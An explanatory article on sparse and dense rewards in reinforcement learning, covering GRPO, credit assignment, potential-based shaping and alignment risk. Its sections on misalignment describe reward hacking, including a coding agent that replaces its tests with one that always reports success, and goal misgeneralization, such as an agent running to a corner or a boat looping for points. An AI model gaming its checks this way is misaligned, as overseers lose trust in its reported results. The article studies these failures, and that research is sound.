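# Sparse rewards in reinforcement learning: general policies and the risk of misalignment

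## The claim and its terms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, with numerical rewards as feedback. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robots and large language models. Whoever sets up the training decides what earns a reward. They can reward the program only when it completes its task, or also give smaller rewards along the way for signs of progress.

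Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, see a possible trade-off in that choice. They argue that completion-only rewards are often necessary for capable and general behaviour, since designers rarely understand a hard task well enough to decide how much reward each step deserves. But such a reward carries almost no information about how or why the program should succeed, which leaves room for methods and goals that nobody wanted. Either claim may be false. Much depends on what "sparse", "general" and "misaligned" mean, and people use all three words loosely.

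### A mouse in a maze

A simulated mouse that has to find cheese in a maze is an *agent*, and the maze is its environment. At each step, the mouse observes something, such as the walls around its cell, and moves in one of four directions. Its *policy* is the learned rule it uses to choose the next action from what it observes. The policy is usually written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in situation s. An untrained mouse might give each direction a probability of 1/4 everywhere, and training changes those probabilities. An *episode* is one attempt, which ends when the mouse finds the cheese or runs out of time.

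After every action the mouse receives a *reward*, which may be zero. Training aims to raise the *return*, the total over the episode:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first step, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a smaller γ gives later rewards less weight.

A *completion reward* might give the mouse 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 for everything else. With γ at 0.95, reaching the cheese on step 20 gives a return of about 0.38, and reaching it on step 40 gives about 0.14. Shorter routes give higher returns, though the reward doesn't indicate which routes are short.

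If the mouse also gets 0.1 for each step that brings it closer to the cheese and loses 0.1 for each step away, the reward becomes *dense*, meaning that it varies at many steps of an episode. Adding rewards for intermediate progress to speed up learning is called *reward shaping*. With it, a mouse that never finds the cheese still learns something from the attempt. But the designer must now decide what "closer" means. If the reward uses straight-line distance, the mouse is drawn into dead ends near the cheese. Using distance along the corridors avoids this, but the designer has to solve the maze first to compute it.

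Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, set up much the same contrast with a simulated two-jointed arm that has to bring its fingertip to a target. Their "guiding" reward is the negative of the distance to the target, with a reward of 1 for being inside it. Their "contact" reward is 1 inside the target and 0 elsewhere. Their "minimum-time" reward is −1 at every step until the fingertip comes almost to rest on the target, which ends the episode. Vasan and colleagues call this last one an extreme form of sparse reward, even though the agent receives it at every step. Because the reward never varies, the agent can tell a good attempt from a bad one only by how long the episode took. So how often a reward arrives is evidently a poor measure of how much an agent can learn from it.

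### Three properties that "sparse" blurs

Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, distinguish two things people mean by "sparse rewards". Under *temporal sparsity*, reward arrives only after a long sequence of actions, and the learner has to work out which of those actions contributed to it. Under *spatial sparsity*, few of the possible behaviours earn any reward. ("Spatial" refers to the space of possible behaviours, not necessarily physical space.) Either can occur without the other. For example, most games give a result only at the end, but a program that plays against a copy of itself wins about as often as it loses, so its reward is delayed but not rare.

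The remaining property concerns what the reward depends on. An *outcome reward* comes from the final result alone, whether it is all-or-nothing or graded. A *process reward* comes from the intermediate steps. Some small cases show how freely the three properties combine:

| Reward | Late? | Rarely earned? | Depends on the result alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for reaching the cheese in a huge maze | yes | yes | yes |
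| One payment at the end of the run for all the steps the mouse took toward the cheese | yes | no | no |
| A thousand doors in every room, and an instant reward for opening the right one | no | yes | no |
| A single arrow, with a score for how near it lands to the bullseye | no | no | yes |
| The share of tests that a finished program passes | yes | no | yes |

Suppose a coding agent works for an hour and earns 0.7 because seven out of ten tests pass. The reward arrives after the last edit and contains no information about how the program came to pass those tests, so there is as much reason to worry about unexamined methods as with a pass-or-fail mark. One might still well call the reward dense, because the score is graded and a clumsy first attempt will usually earn something. If the designer now requires all ten tests to pass, the reward also becomes rare, but it still arrives at the end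 and contains no information about the method.

Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, built a task in which only the timing of the reward varies. Their agent sees ten symbols and must repeat them in reverse order. In one version each correct symbol earns its share of the reward immediately, and in the other the same total comes at the end of the episode. They also object to the word "sparse" because it conflates how often a reward comes with what behaviour it supports.

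Another of their tasks supports this. An agent has to find an invisible path across a grid by probing, and each false step sends it back to the start. When rewarded only for success, an agent with one type of memory network (RetNet) succeeded in 16% of test episodes. Adding a reward of 0.1 for progress along the path raised that to 75%. When the extra reward was instead given equally often for re-entering squares the agent already knew, success fell to 7%. Those rewards were also far smaller, less than a thousandth of a point each, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of which behavior was rewarded. It does show that making rewards denser can lower the success rate.

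How rare a reward is depends on both the reward and the starting policy. A mouse that wanders at random will often find the cheese in a maze of nine cells but may never find it in a maze of ten thousand. Vasan and colleagues measured rarity by letting an untrained policy act for 20,000 steps and counting how often it hit the target. They took an average of ten hits as enough for learning to succeed. The same reward can be much less rare for a policy that starts with some competence, such as a language model already trained on a great deal of text.

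These distinctions matter for the trade-off because its two sides depend on different properties of the reward. Learning is difficult when reward is late or rare, and in Vastola and Rajan's mathematical model rarity causes nearly all of the difficulty. The worry about alignment comes mostly from reward that depends only on the result. A remedy for one problem may do nothing for the other. In an easier maze, for example, the mouse gets more cheese, but the designer still knows nothing about how the mouse reached it.

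### What "general" can mean

The claim that completion rewards produce more general policies can mean any of three things, and people often cite evidence for one as evidence for another.

The weakest reading is that the policy performs better on the task it trained on. Vasan and colleagues found this with their simulated arm. Agents with the minimum-time reward learned more slowly and erratically than those with the guiding reward, but their final policies reached the target about three times faster on the easier version of the task and about twice as fast on the harder one. This advantage is somewhat surprising, but it is on a task the arm had practised throughout training.

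A policy can also be general through transfer, which means coping with situations that were not part of its training. A mouse has this kind of generality if it finds the cheese in a maze it has never seen. This sense matters most for the argument about AI, because people both hope for and fear systems that handle tasks their designers did not foresee.

Lastly, a single reward scheme may serve many tasks. Vasan and colleagues used a reward of −1 per step on four different physical robots, and each learned to work from camera images within two to three hours. Reusing the scheme spares engineers a lot of work, but only the scheme was general, since each robot learned a separate policy for its own task.

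A well-known case for transfer comes from "The Era of Experience", an essay by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton. In a passage that the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes quotes in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, they point out that achieving a simple goal in a complex environment may require a wide variety of skills. A mouse that had to find cheese in a real city would need to learn about doors, traffic and cats. The argument is plausible, but it rests mostly on the complexity of the city, since a mouse rewarded for each step closer would have to deal with the cats as well. It favors completion rewards only if rewards for steps would hold the mouse back, for instance by tying it to the designer's idea of a good route. Silver and Sutton also concede that a single reward does not, on the surface, seem likely to produce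 an AI that users can steer toward whatever they want, and they propose a reward that users can adjust.

### Two ways to be misaligned

*Reward hacking* is earning high reward without doing what the designer intended. In an example from Byrnes's *Reward function design*, an agent earns points when its code passes a set of tests. The agent replaces the tests with a line that always reports success. A mouse that learned to trip the cheese sensor without going near the cheese would also be reward hacking.

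In other cases the reward is right, but the agent learns a different goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a famous example in which a video-game agent was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. In the maze, if the cheese is always in the top-right corner during training, "go to the corner" is a *proxy goal*, meaning a goal that leads to nearly the same behaviour as the intended one in training but not elsewhere.

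*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines this failure exactly. Training rewards the agent according to some function R, the intended objective, and then something about the environment changes. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs if the agent now earns little reward under R because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different function, R′. The definition requires capable behavior, so it excludes a mouse that freezes in an unfamiliar maze, which has failed to generalize but has not shown any other goal.

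The reward an agent earns while misbehaving usually distinguishes the two failures. The agent that tampers with its tests gets full marks, while the mouse that goes to an empty corner gets nothing. Byrnes, in *The technical alignment problem*, applies two common terms to the pair, calling reward hacking (also "specification gaming") a failure of outer alignment and goal misgeneralization a failure of inner alignment.

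An agent can train on the right reward and still learn the wrong goal. Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook defines reinforcement learning as learning to maximize a numerical reward, and people often infer from this that a sufficiently smart policy will itself aim at reward. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay about methods that adjust a policy directly, disputes that inference. In the maze, reward makes some of the mouse's moves more likely. The designer's choice of reward does not settle whether the trained mouse pursues reward, cheese or the corner.

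The boundary between the two failures isn't perfectly sharp. Google Research's *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards* describes an agent that must rely on written directions to cross a grid it cannot see. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so routes that ignore the directions but still reach the goal get the full reward. The reward therefore reinforces behavior the designers didn't want. Yet a policy that learned from those routes will look fine until the directions change, much like the mouse that heads for the corner. Google Research calls such a reward "underspecified" and treats this as a separate problem from how few routes get any reward.

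### The argument in premises

Different parts of the case for a trade-off come from different writers. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has proposed treating guidance toward a rare reward as a hint to the learner, separate from the reward itself. Richard Ngo, also an alignment researcher, has described how subgoals that help with many tasks could become goals in their own right. Byrnes has written at length on how reward functions can give an AI aims that nobody intended.

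Two essays by the blogger porby come closest to stating both halves of the claim. *Implied utilities of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow* argues that the more constraints a reward imposes, the fewer goals remain compatible with training, so sparse rewards leave more undesirable goals open to an agent. *Instrumentality makes agents agenty* adds in a footnote that tighter constraints may reduce capability. But porby mainly compares reinforcement learning agents with models that learn to predict text, which get a correction on every output. Neither essay measures the effect of switching the same agent from rewards for each step to a reward only for completing the task.

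Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. **On many hard tasks, designers cannot reward the steps without distorting what the agent learns.** Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, observe that reward functions often mix people's *terminal goals*, things they want for themselves, with *instrumental goals*, things they want as means to something else. Agents that collect the step rewards and neglect the task are evidence for this premise. Proofs that some kinds of shaping leave the best policy unchanged are evidence against it.
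2. **Completion rewards therefore produce more general policies.** The direct test is to train the same agent under both kinds of reward and then give it tasks it has not met. Better scores on the training task support only the weakest reading.
3. **A completion reward fits many different goals and methods equally well.** For a reward that depends on the result alone, this is close to true by definition. What needs evidence is how many of the alternatives a real learner can reach, and for that one can move trained agents to places where the intended goal and its proxy come apart, or watch what coding agents do when cheating would pass the check.
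4. **Training picks goals or methods nobody wanted often enough to matter.** Room for a bad goal does not make it likely. Studies of what trained systems actually pursue bear on this, as do experiments on whether a habit such as cheating on tests spreads to other behaviour.
5. **Nothing else supplies the missing constraint at an acceptable cost.** Designers might score the steps after all, monitor the agent's reasoning, or start from a model that already behaves decently. Comparisons of step and outcome supervision on the same problems are the most relevant evidence.

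If all five premises are true, then general capability that depends on completion rewards comes with a harder alignment problem. If the second is false, there is no dilemma, because designers could supervise the steps without losing generality, whereas if the fifth is false, the dilemma is reduced to extra engineering work.

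## How a single reward at the end of a task trains a policy

A policy learns from a completion reward by comparing attempts. It tries the same task many times, and training makes the actions in the successful attempts more probable. Because nobody has to know which of those actions helped, the method is easy to apply to tasks that designers don't understand, but it is also inefficient, and sometimes the policy learns nothing.

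### One update, step by step

Suppose the mouse makes 16 attempts at one maze and finds the cheese in one of them. A basic update goes like this:

1. Record each attempt, with what the mouse observed at every step and which way it moved.
2. Score each attempt 1 if the mouse found the cheese and 0 if it didn't.
3. Subtract the average score, here 1/16, from each score. The result is the attempt's *advantage*, which measures how much better than usual it went.
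4. Adjust the policy slightly, so that every action in an attempt with a positive advantage becomes more probable and every action in an attempt with a negative advantage becomes less probable.

The mouse then makes 16 fresh attempts with the adjusted policy.

In practice the policy is usually a neural network with a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters θ. The update moves them in the direction

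∇J(θ) ≈ average over attempts of (R − b) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where J is the expected score, R is the score of one attempt and b is the average score, or *baseline*. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change to the parameters that most quickly raises the probability of the action taken at step t. The formula adds up these changes over a whole attempt and multiplies the sum by one number. This is a *policy gradient*, and the simplest algorithm that uses it, REINFORCE, dates from 1992.

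The formula has no terms for how the maze responds to each move. The probability of an attempt is the product of the policy's probability of choosing each move and the maze's probability of responding as it did. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the maze's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on θ. The score doesn't have to be differentiable, so it can come from a cheese sensor, a set of software tests or a person's verdict.

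Subtracting the baseline reduces the noise in the update from one batch of attempts to the next. It doesn't change the direction of the update on average, because probabilities must add up to 1, so an equal push on every possible attempt cancels out.

### Sixteen attempts at one question

For a language model, an action is the choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word), and an attempt is a whole answer. A widely used training method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It samples a group of answers to the same question and computes each answer's advantage as

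Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Every token in the answer gets this same advantage. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict the expected reward from each point in the answer. That network is usually about as large as the policy itself, and DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, point out that its job is inherently difficult when only the final result earns a reward. GRPO does without it. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the group's average score already estimates how well the policy does on that question.

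With one success in 16, the mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation about 0.242. The success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.0625)/0.242, or about +3.87, and each failure gets about −0.26. Other results give other values:

| Successes out of 16 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
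| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none to score |

A single success carries as much weight as the 15 failures combined. Suppose the mouse chooses each of four directions at a junction with probability 1/4, using a simple policy that stores one adjustable number per direction. A step of size 0.1 on the successful attempt alone, if the mouse went left, raises the probability of left to about 0.33. The same step on one failed attempt that went left lowers it only to about 0.245.

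If all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change. One mouse may have stopped one cell short of the cheese while another never left the start, but this difference doesn't affect the update.

If attempts are independent, all 16 in a group fail with probability (1 − p)¹⁶, where p is the success rate. *I-SDPO* (2026) puts this at about 0.185 when p is 10%. The chance that a group contains at least one success is about 56% when p is 5%, 15% when p is 1%, and 1.6% when p is 0.1%. At a success rate of 0.1%, the learner therefore needs around 1,000 attempts to get one group it can use.

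This takes a lot of computation when attempts are long. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Every Rollout Fails*, trained language models to fix software, and one of their models averaged 83.7 turns per attempt, so 1,000 attempts would take about 84,000 turns. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) finds that models do worse when every attempt fails on a larger share of their training problems, with a correlation of −0.86. That isn't strong evidence that these failures cause the poor performance, since a weaker model will fail more often anyway.

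### Credit for actions that did nothing

Suppose the successful mouse ran two laps around a pillar before it took the right corridors. Each move in those laps gets the same +3.87 as the turn that led to the cheese. If another mouse made nineteen correct turns and one wrong one, each of the twenty gets −0.26. Working out which actions deserve credit for a result is the *credit assignment* problem.

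Credit assignment, or working out which actions led to the reward, gets harder as attempts get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on this problem in language models. An answer to a school-level maths problem may take about 500 tokens and one to a hard competition problem over 30,000, while a tool-using agent routinely uses 100,000 to 500,000. If such an agent fails because of one bad tool call on its third turn, dozens of sensible later actions get the same penalty as the bad call.

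The method works anyway because errors of this kind tend to cancel out over many attempts. Suppose the mouse finds the cheese in 1 attempt out of 16, whether or not it runs laps. Then the laps get a push of +3.87 in one attempt out of 16 and −0.26 in the other 15, which averages to zero. A turn that doubles the chance of success to 1 in 8 gets an average push of about +0.26. But the individual pushes vary so much that the mouse has to make that turn in nearly 30 attempts before the average exceeds its typical random error.

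Training updates that average to zero do not remove the laps. Discounting the reward eventually makes them fade, because they delay the cheese. If the reward is only a pass or fail at the end, a harmless habit can persist indefinitely.

Researchers have tried to assign credit more precisely without changing what counts as success. *R³L* (2026) compares two attempts that are identical up to some turn and then diverge, one to success and one to failure. It trains only on the part after the split, since the shared part can't explain the difference. This requires going back to the same situation and trying something else, which is useful because, as Zhang proves, a record of what an agent saw, what it did and what rewards it received may not be enough to determine even whether an action helped or hurt. Something the agent didn't see may have influenced both the action and the result.

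Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, measured how much computation it takes to credit each part of a solution separately. They cut each solution to a maths problem at five points and had the model finish it four times from each cut. Each segment's credit was the change in the share of correct endings between its start and its end. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy was 1.5 percentage points higher than with ordinary GRPO after the same number of updates.

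But the extra endings used 91% of all the tokens the model generated. With the same total number of tokens, the finer method made 50 updates, compared with 584 for ordinary GRPO, and finished 14.3 points behind. With equal training time, it was still 7.8 points behind.

So crude credit assignment can be a worthwhile tradeoff, at least when each attempt takes little compute. The solutions in that comparison were at most 380 tokens long. When Singh and colleagues allowed 768 tokens, the gap on an equal token budget was 6.6 points. I would not extend the result to agents that work for hundreds of thousands of tokens.

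### How much one result can teach

Information theory puts a ceiling on what a learner can get from a pass-or-fail result. If the success rate is p, one result carries on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

A pass/fail reward gives an average of exactly 1 bit of information per attempt when the success rate is 50%. The average falls to about 0.47 bits at 10%, 0.08 at 1%, and 0.01 at 0.1%. At a 1% success rate, a success gives about 6.6 bits, but on average 99 out of 100 results are failures that the learner could have predicted.

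In *bits per sample*, the podcaster Dwarkesh contrasts learning from a completion reward with pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token of existing text. In pretraining, the model sees the right token whether or not it guessed correctly. If it had given that token a probability of 1%, seeing it provides 6.6 bits of information. When a learner with a completion reward guesses wrong, it finds out only that the guess was wrong.

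In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord also accounts for the length of each attempt. He estimates that pretraining provides up to 16 bits of information per token early on and about 3 later, while an answer of more than 10,000 tokens graded only pass or fail provides less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a million tokens, he estimates that RL provides roughly a millionth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining.

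Ord stresses that these are upper limits, so a model may learn much less from either kind of training. Some bits are also more useful than others, since a model nearly always benefits from learning whether the program worked but usually not from learning the exact wording of a hasty internet comment.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows that a small amount of feedback can greatly improve a model. DeepSeek-AI trained it by reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, with one reward for a correct final result and another for putting its reasoning and its answer between the right markers. Its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Training used 10,400 updates of 512 answers each, about 5.3 million answers in total. At one bit per answer, the correctness rewards carried at most two-thirds of a megabyte of information. But the model started at 15.6% accuracy, and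 at that rate a group of 16 answers usually contains both successes and failures.

### Late rewards and rare rewards in a solvable model

A long task with a completion reward usually makes the reward both late and rare, so experience with such tasks doesn't settle which of the two does the damage. Vastola and Rajan built a mathematical model in which they can vary each separately. An agent chooses M velocities in a row, one per time step, and tries to end up on a target. Its return is

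G = −(effort) + g · (κ/2π)^(D/2) · exp(−κ · distance²/2)

The effort term is a small penalty for moving fast, g sets the size of the reward for reaching the target, D is the number of spatial dimensions, and the distance is between the agent's final position and the target. A large κ makes reward rare, because the agent has to finish within about 1/√κ of the target to earn much. A large M delays the reward, because the agent takes more actions before receiving it.

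The agent adds random noise to its velocities and learns by REINFORCE. The strength of the target's effect on learning depends on what Vastola and Rajan call the *hitting probability*, which is proportional to exp(−d²/2). The variable d is the distance between the agent's average endpoint and the target, measured in units of an effective target size. This size combines the target's actual width with the spread of the agent's noise, because an agent whose attempts are more spread out can hit a target further from its average endpoint.

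When d is below about 1, the agent hits the target often and its error shrinks exponentially. An agent with a large d rarely hits the target, so it barely changes and keeps missing. The learning time then grows roughly as exp(d²/2)/d². An agent that starts five target sizes away (d = 5) takes more than fifty times as long to learn as one that starts four away (d = 4). The time also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, because the agent has to be right in all of them at once.

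The number of time steps M does not appear in this result. Late reward has a milder effect in the model. The agent first learns to reach the target by a crooked path, then straightens the path to save effort. This second phase is slower, but the error still shrinks exponentially for any number of steps, at a rate proportional to the effort penalty. Without that penalty, the agent would reach the target but keep the initial crookedness of its path, because every route there would earn the same reward.

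Vastola and Rajan are careful not to overstate their result. Their policy is linear and has separate parameters for each time step, and the agent cannot react to anything that happens during the episode. To make their equations solvable, they also assume a small learning rate and so many episodes that chance averages out. This assumption matters more for comparing late rewards with rare ones, because chance makes credit assignment slow, as with the turn that the mouse had to make in nearly 30 attempts. The model therefore gives good reason to worry about rare rewards but much weaker reason to stop worrying about late ones.

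### A video model that learned mazes but not FlowFree

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, found the same divide with a real neural network. Their model solves puzzles by generating short videos. In a maze, it has to draw a path to the goal without crossing walls, and in FlowFree, it has to join pairs of coloured dots with paths that don't overlap. The model first learned from videos of correct solutions, after which it solved 66.1% of mazes but only 2.4% of FlowFree puzzles.

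Zhu and colleagues then trained it with a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for anything else. After 1,000 steps, success on mazes had risen to 72.9%. Success on FlowFree stayed between 2.3% and 2.6% throughout, ending at 2.5%.

They attribute this to having too few successes to compare with failures. That is probably right, but the average success rate alone doesn't establish it. They sampled a group of 16 videos for each puzzle, and if every FlowFree puzzle had a 2.4% chance of success, about a third of the groups would contain at least one success. The successes may well have been concentrated in a few easy puzzles. If the model could solve 5% of the puzzles about half the time and the rest never, its average would be much the same, but only about one group in twenty would contain both successes and failures. *I-SDPO* notes more generally that the share of empty groups depends on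 how success rates vary between questions.

On FlowFree, a graded reward raised success to 7.9%, higher than a pass-or-fail reward did. It gave partial credit for valid paths, connected regions of colour and coverage of the grid, with 35% of its weight on leaving the original dots in place. On mazes, a graded reward reached 72.2%, about the same as pass or fail. The graded reward was easier to earn, but both kinds came only after the model had finished the whole video. These results fit Vastola and Rajan's account, though two puzzles are limited evidence. The gain on FlowFree also came from changing what the model was rewarded for.

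### Making the first success likelier

Designers can often make early successes more common without changing the reward, most importantly through pretraining. DeepSeek-AI note that their base model was pretrained on a great deal of mathematics and code, so it could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. In an experiment in *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning made the model's most common answer to a question more likely to be right, but it did not raise the chance that at least one of many answers was right. Here, training seems to have made the model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve. The model was fairly small and dates from 2024, and the result may not hold for longer training or harder tasks.

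Demonstrations also leave the reward unchanged. Hou and colleagues started with a model that fixed 11.2% of the software problems in a standard benchmark. Reinforcement learning alone brought it to 15.9%. When the model first imitated successful attempts by a much larger model, it reached 21.5%, and reinforcement learning then raised that to 24.4%. Demonstrations made much less difference for a stronger model that already fixed 53.2%. After reinforcement learning, it fixed 58.4% without them and 59.9% with them.

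Full demonstrations of long tasks take a lot of resources to produce, so Hou and colleagues also tried shorter ones. When all the learner's attempts at a task failed, the larger model took over partway through one of them, worked for a limited number of turns and handed control back. The learner then imitated only the stretches after which it had succeeded. This gave the weaker model its best score, 25.7%.

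Demonstrations can also hold a model back. DeepSeek-AI left them out of R1-Zero's training because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model explored. When they later used a few thousand examples to make a more readable model, an early version scored 59.0% on the mathematics competition, compared with R1-Zero's 77.9%. They attribute the lower score to the small number of examples. The finished model scored 79.8%. Demonstrations therefore affect which methods a model uses, even when the reward is the same.

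A *curriculum* changes which tasks the learner gets, usually moving from easier to harder ones. The mouse might start in a maze of nine cells and move to larger ones as it improves. Singh and colleagues tested a curriculum that favors questions the model has about an even chance of answering correctly. For each update, they drew 24 questions, predicted the model's success rate on each, and trained on the six closest to 50% plus two random ones. With an equal token budget, this raised accuracy by 1.7 points for one small model and 0.8 for another. These gains are small, and ordinary GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of them. As Dwarkesh observes, self-play produces a curriculum automatically, because the odds of winning are roughly even.

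An agent can be made to explore by changing its reward or, with the reward unchanged, by making its policy more random. In Vastola and Rajan's model, the ideal amount of randomness makes learning time grow with the cube of the starting distance instead of exponentially, but calculating that amount requires knowing where the target is. They also found that if the agent's observations vary a lot between episodes, learning itself at first makes the agent's aim more scattered, which raises the number of hits.

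An *exploration bonus*, by contrast, changes the reward by adding to it when the agent reaches unfamiliar situations. A mouse trained with one may therefore get a high reward by exploring the maze and ignoring the cheese. Designers can gradually reduce the bonus to zero during training so that only the cheese is rewarded by the end, but the mouse may keep habits it formed earlier.

A penalty for every step also changes the reward, and how much it helps depends on the learning method. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) describes a 1993 result about Q-learning, a method that estimates the return from each action in each situation. If all estimates start at zero and only the goal earns a reward, the agent wanders at random until it reaches the goal, which can take time exponential in the number of situations. With a penalty of 1 per step, every action the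 agent has tried gets a lower estimate than the ones it hasn't, so it explores systematically and needs only polynomial time. GRPO would not get this benefit, because sixteen mice that all run out of time have received the same total penalty, so their advantages are again zero.

Hindsight experience replay replaces the goal of a failed attempt with one the agent did reach, then scores the attempt as a success. Reward shaping keeps the original goal but adds extra rewards, which can change which policy is best depending on how the designer calculates them.

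## How rewards for intermediate steps change what is learned

When a completion reward is too rare for an agent to learn from, engineers can reward progress as well. They have done so for decades, and several of the best-known failures in reinforcement learning came from this practice.

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to steer a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding closer but did not penalize it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles, earning reward each time it approached the goal. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a place where it could loop and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it never finished the race. Marklund and colleagues count both among many recorded cases in which a designer rewarded means as well as ends. The means in these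 cases were riding toward the goal and hitting the targets.

In 2017, Ivaylo Popov and colleagues trained a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one. Part of its reward depended on the height of the red block's underside, which is high when the block sits on top of another. This was meant to encourage stacking, but the arm simply turned the red block upside down. Giving each bonus only once would have stopped the bicycle and the boat, but not the arm, because its failure didn't involve a loop.

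### Guidance that cancels out

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of guidance in 1999 that cannot change which policy is best. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which might express how promising the situation looks. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the ordinary one. They proved that any policy that is optimal with these extra rewards is also optimal without them, and vice versa. They also proved a converse. For any extra reward that does not have this form, there is some environment in which it makes a worse policy look best.

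The extra rewards cancel because the agent gains γΦ(s′) on arriving in a situation and loses Φ(s′) on leaving it one step later, when discounting multiplies the loss by γ. Over an episode of T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left, where s₀ is the first situation and s_T the last. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, this becomes −Φ(s₀), which the agent's actions can't change.

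Take a mouse in the cell next to the cheese, with a reward of 1 for the cheese and γ at 0.95. A naive designer adds 0.2 for every step closer and nothing for steps away, as with the bicycle. A careful designer uses a potential of −0.2 for each cell of distance. The mouse's cell then has a potential of −0.2, the cell behind it −0.4, and the cheese 0. Stepping back earns 0.95 × (−0.4) + 0.2 = −0.18, returning earns 0.95 × (−0.2) + 0.4 = 0.21, and eating earns an extra 0.2. The returns are:

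| What the mouse does | Cheese alone | With the naive bonus | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats at once | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Steps back, returns, then eats | 0.90 | 1.27 | 1.10 |
| Paces back and forth forever | 0 | 1.95 | 0.20 |

With the naive bonus, the best of these policies is never to eat. The potential adds exactly 0.2 to every row, so the policies' ranking stays the same. A potential based on the height of the red block's underside would likewise have given Popov's arm no net reward over a whole episode for turning the block over.

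Small departures from the formula can matter a lot. Knox points out in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that even adding the same constant to every reward can change the best policy when episodes vary in length. A reward of −1 per step makes the mouse hurry. If the designer adds 2 to every reward, the mouse gets 1 for each step away from the cheese, so it does best to stay away.

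### What the theorem leaves open

The potential has to be zero at the end of every episode, including episodes that run out of time. Otherwise a mouse that is near the cheese at the time limit keeps some of the extra reward. Knox adds that people often overlook other assumptions behind the result, such as the assumption that the learner stores a separate entry for every situation. A neural network doesn't do this, so what it learns in one corridor affects what it does in others.

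A bigger gap is that the theorem concerns optimal policies, while real training stops well short of them. Guidance of this kind makes no difference to methods that use only each attempt's total reward, because the cancellation that makes it safe also leaves every total with the same extra −Φ(s₀). In GRPO, for example, this term disappears when the update subtracts the average. Methods that estimate how good each situation is can benefit, because adding a potential is equivalent to giving the learner better starting estimates.

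The theorem doesn't cover new situations either. If the cheese is always in the same corner during training, going to the cheese and going to the corner may both be optimal, and both stay optimal whatever potential the designer adds. But the guidance affects the order in which the mouse learns things, so it may affect which policy training finds. If the designer bases the guidance on distance to the corner, the mouse may well first learn to head for the corner. Knox similarly asks what happens if someone moves the goal in a grid world where the designer has marked the right move in every cell.

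### A small bonus and the worst possible policy

Most guidance does not have the safe form, and Marklund and colleagues built a simple example to show that even a small amount of the unsafe kind can be ruinous. Its three states can be pictured as a nest, a cold tunnel and some cheese. The mouse spends most of its time in the nest, where the reward is 0. When it tries to leave, the door to the tunnel opens with probability ε on each step. The tunnel gives a reward of −1 per step and leads to the cheese, which gives a reward of M. After eating, the mouse returns to the nest. It can also choose to stay in the nest or the tunnel. The process never ends, so the mouse's score is its average reward per step.

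Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. A round trip takes 102 steps on average, with 100 in the nest, one in the tunnel and one at the cheese. The mouse earns 99 per trip, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best possible average. The worst possible average is −1, which the mouse gets by entering the tunnel and staying there.

Suppose the designer notices that the tunnel leads to cheese and sets the tunnel's reward to 5, a twentieth of the reward for the cheese. Staying in the tunnel then earns 5 per step, while a round trip earns 105 in 102 steps, or 1.03 per step. The best policy under the new reward is to stay in the tunnel forever, which averages −1 under the true reward.

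Staying in the tunnel is better whenever the reward there exceeds εM/(1 + ε), which is about 0.99 here. With a reward of 0.9, the mouse would keep making round trips and the bonus would do no harm. The mouse can collect the bonus on every step but reaches the cheese only once in 102 steps, so a designer who only compares 5 with 100 will mistakenly think the bonus is small.

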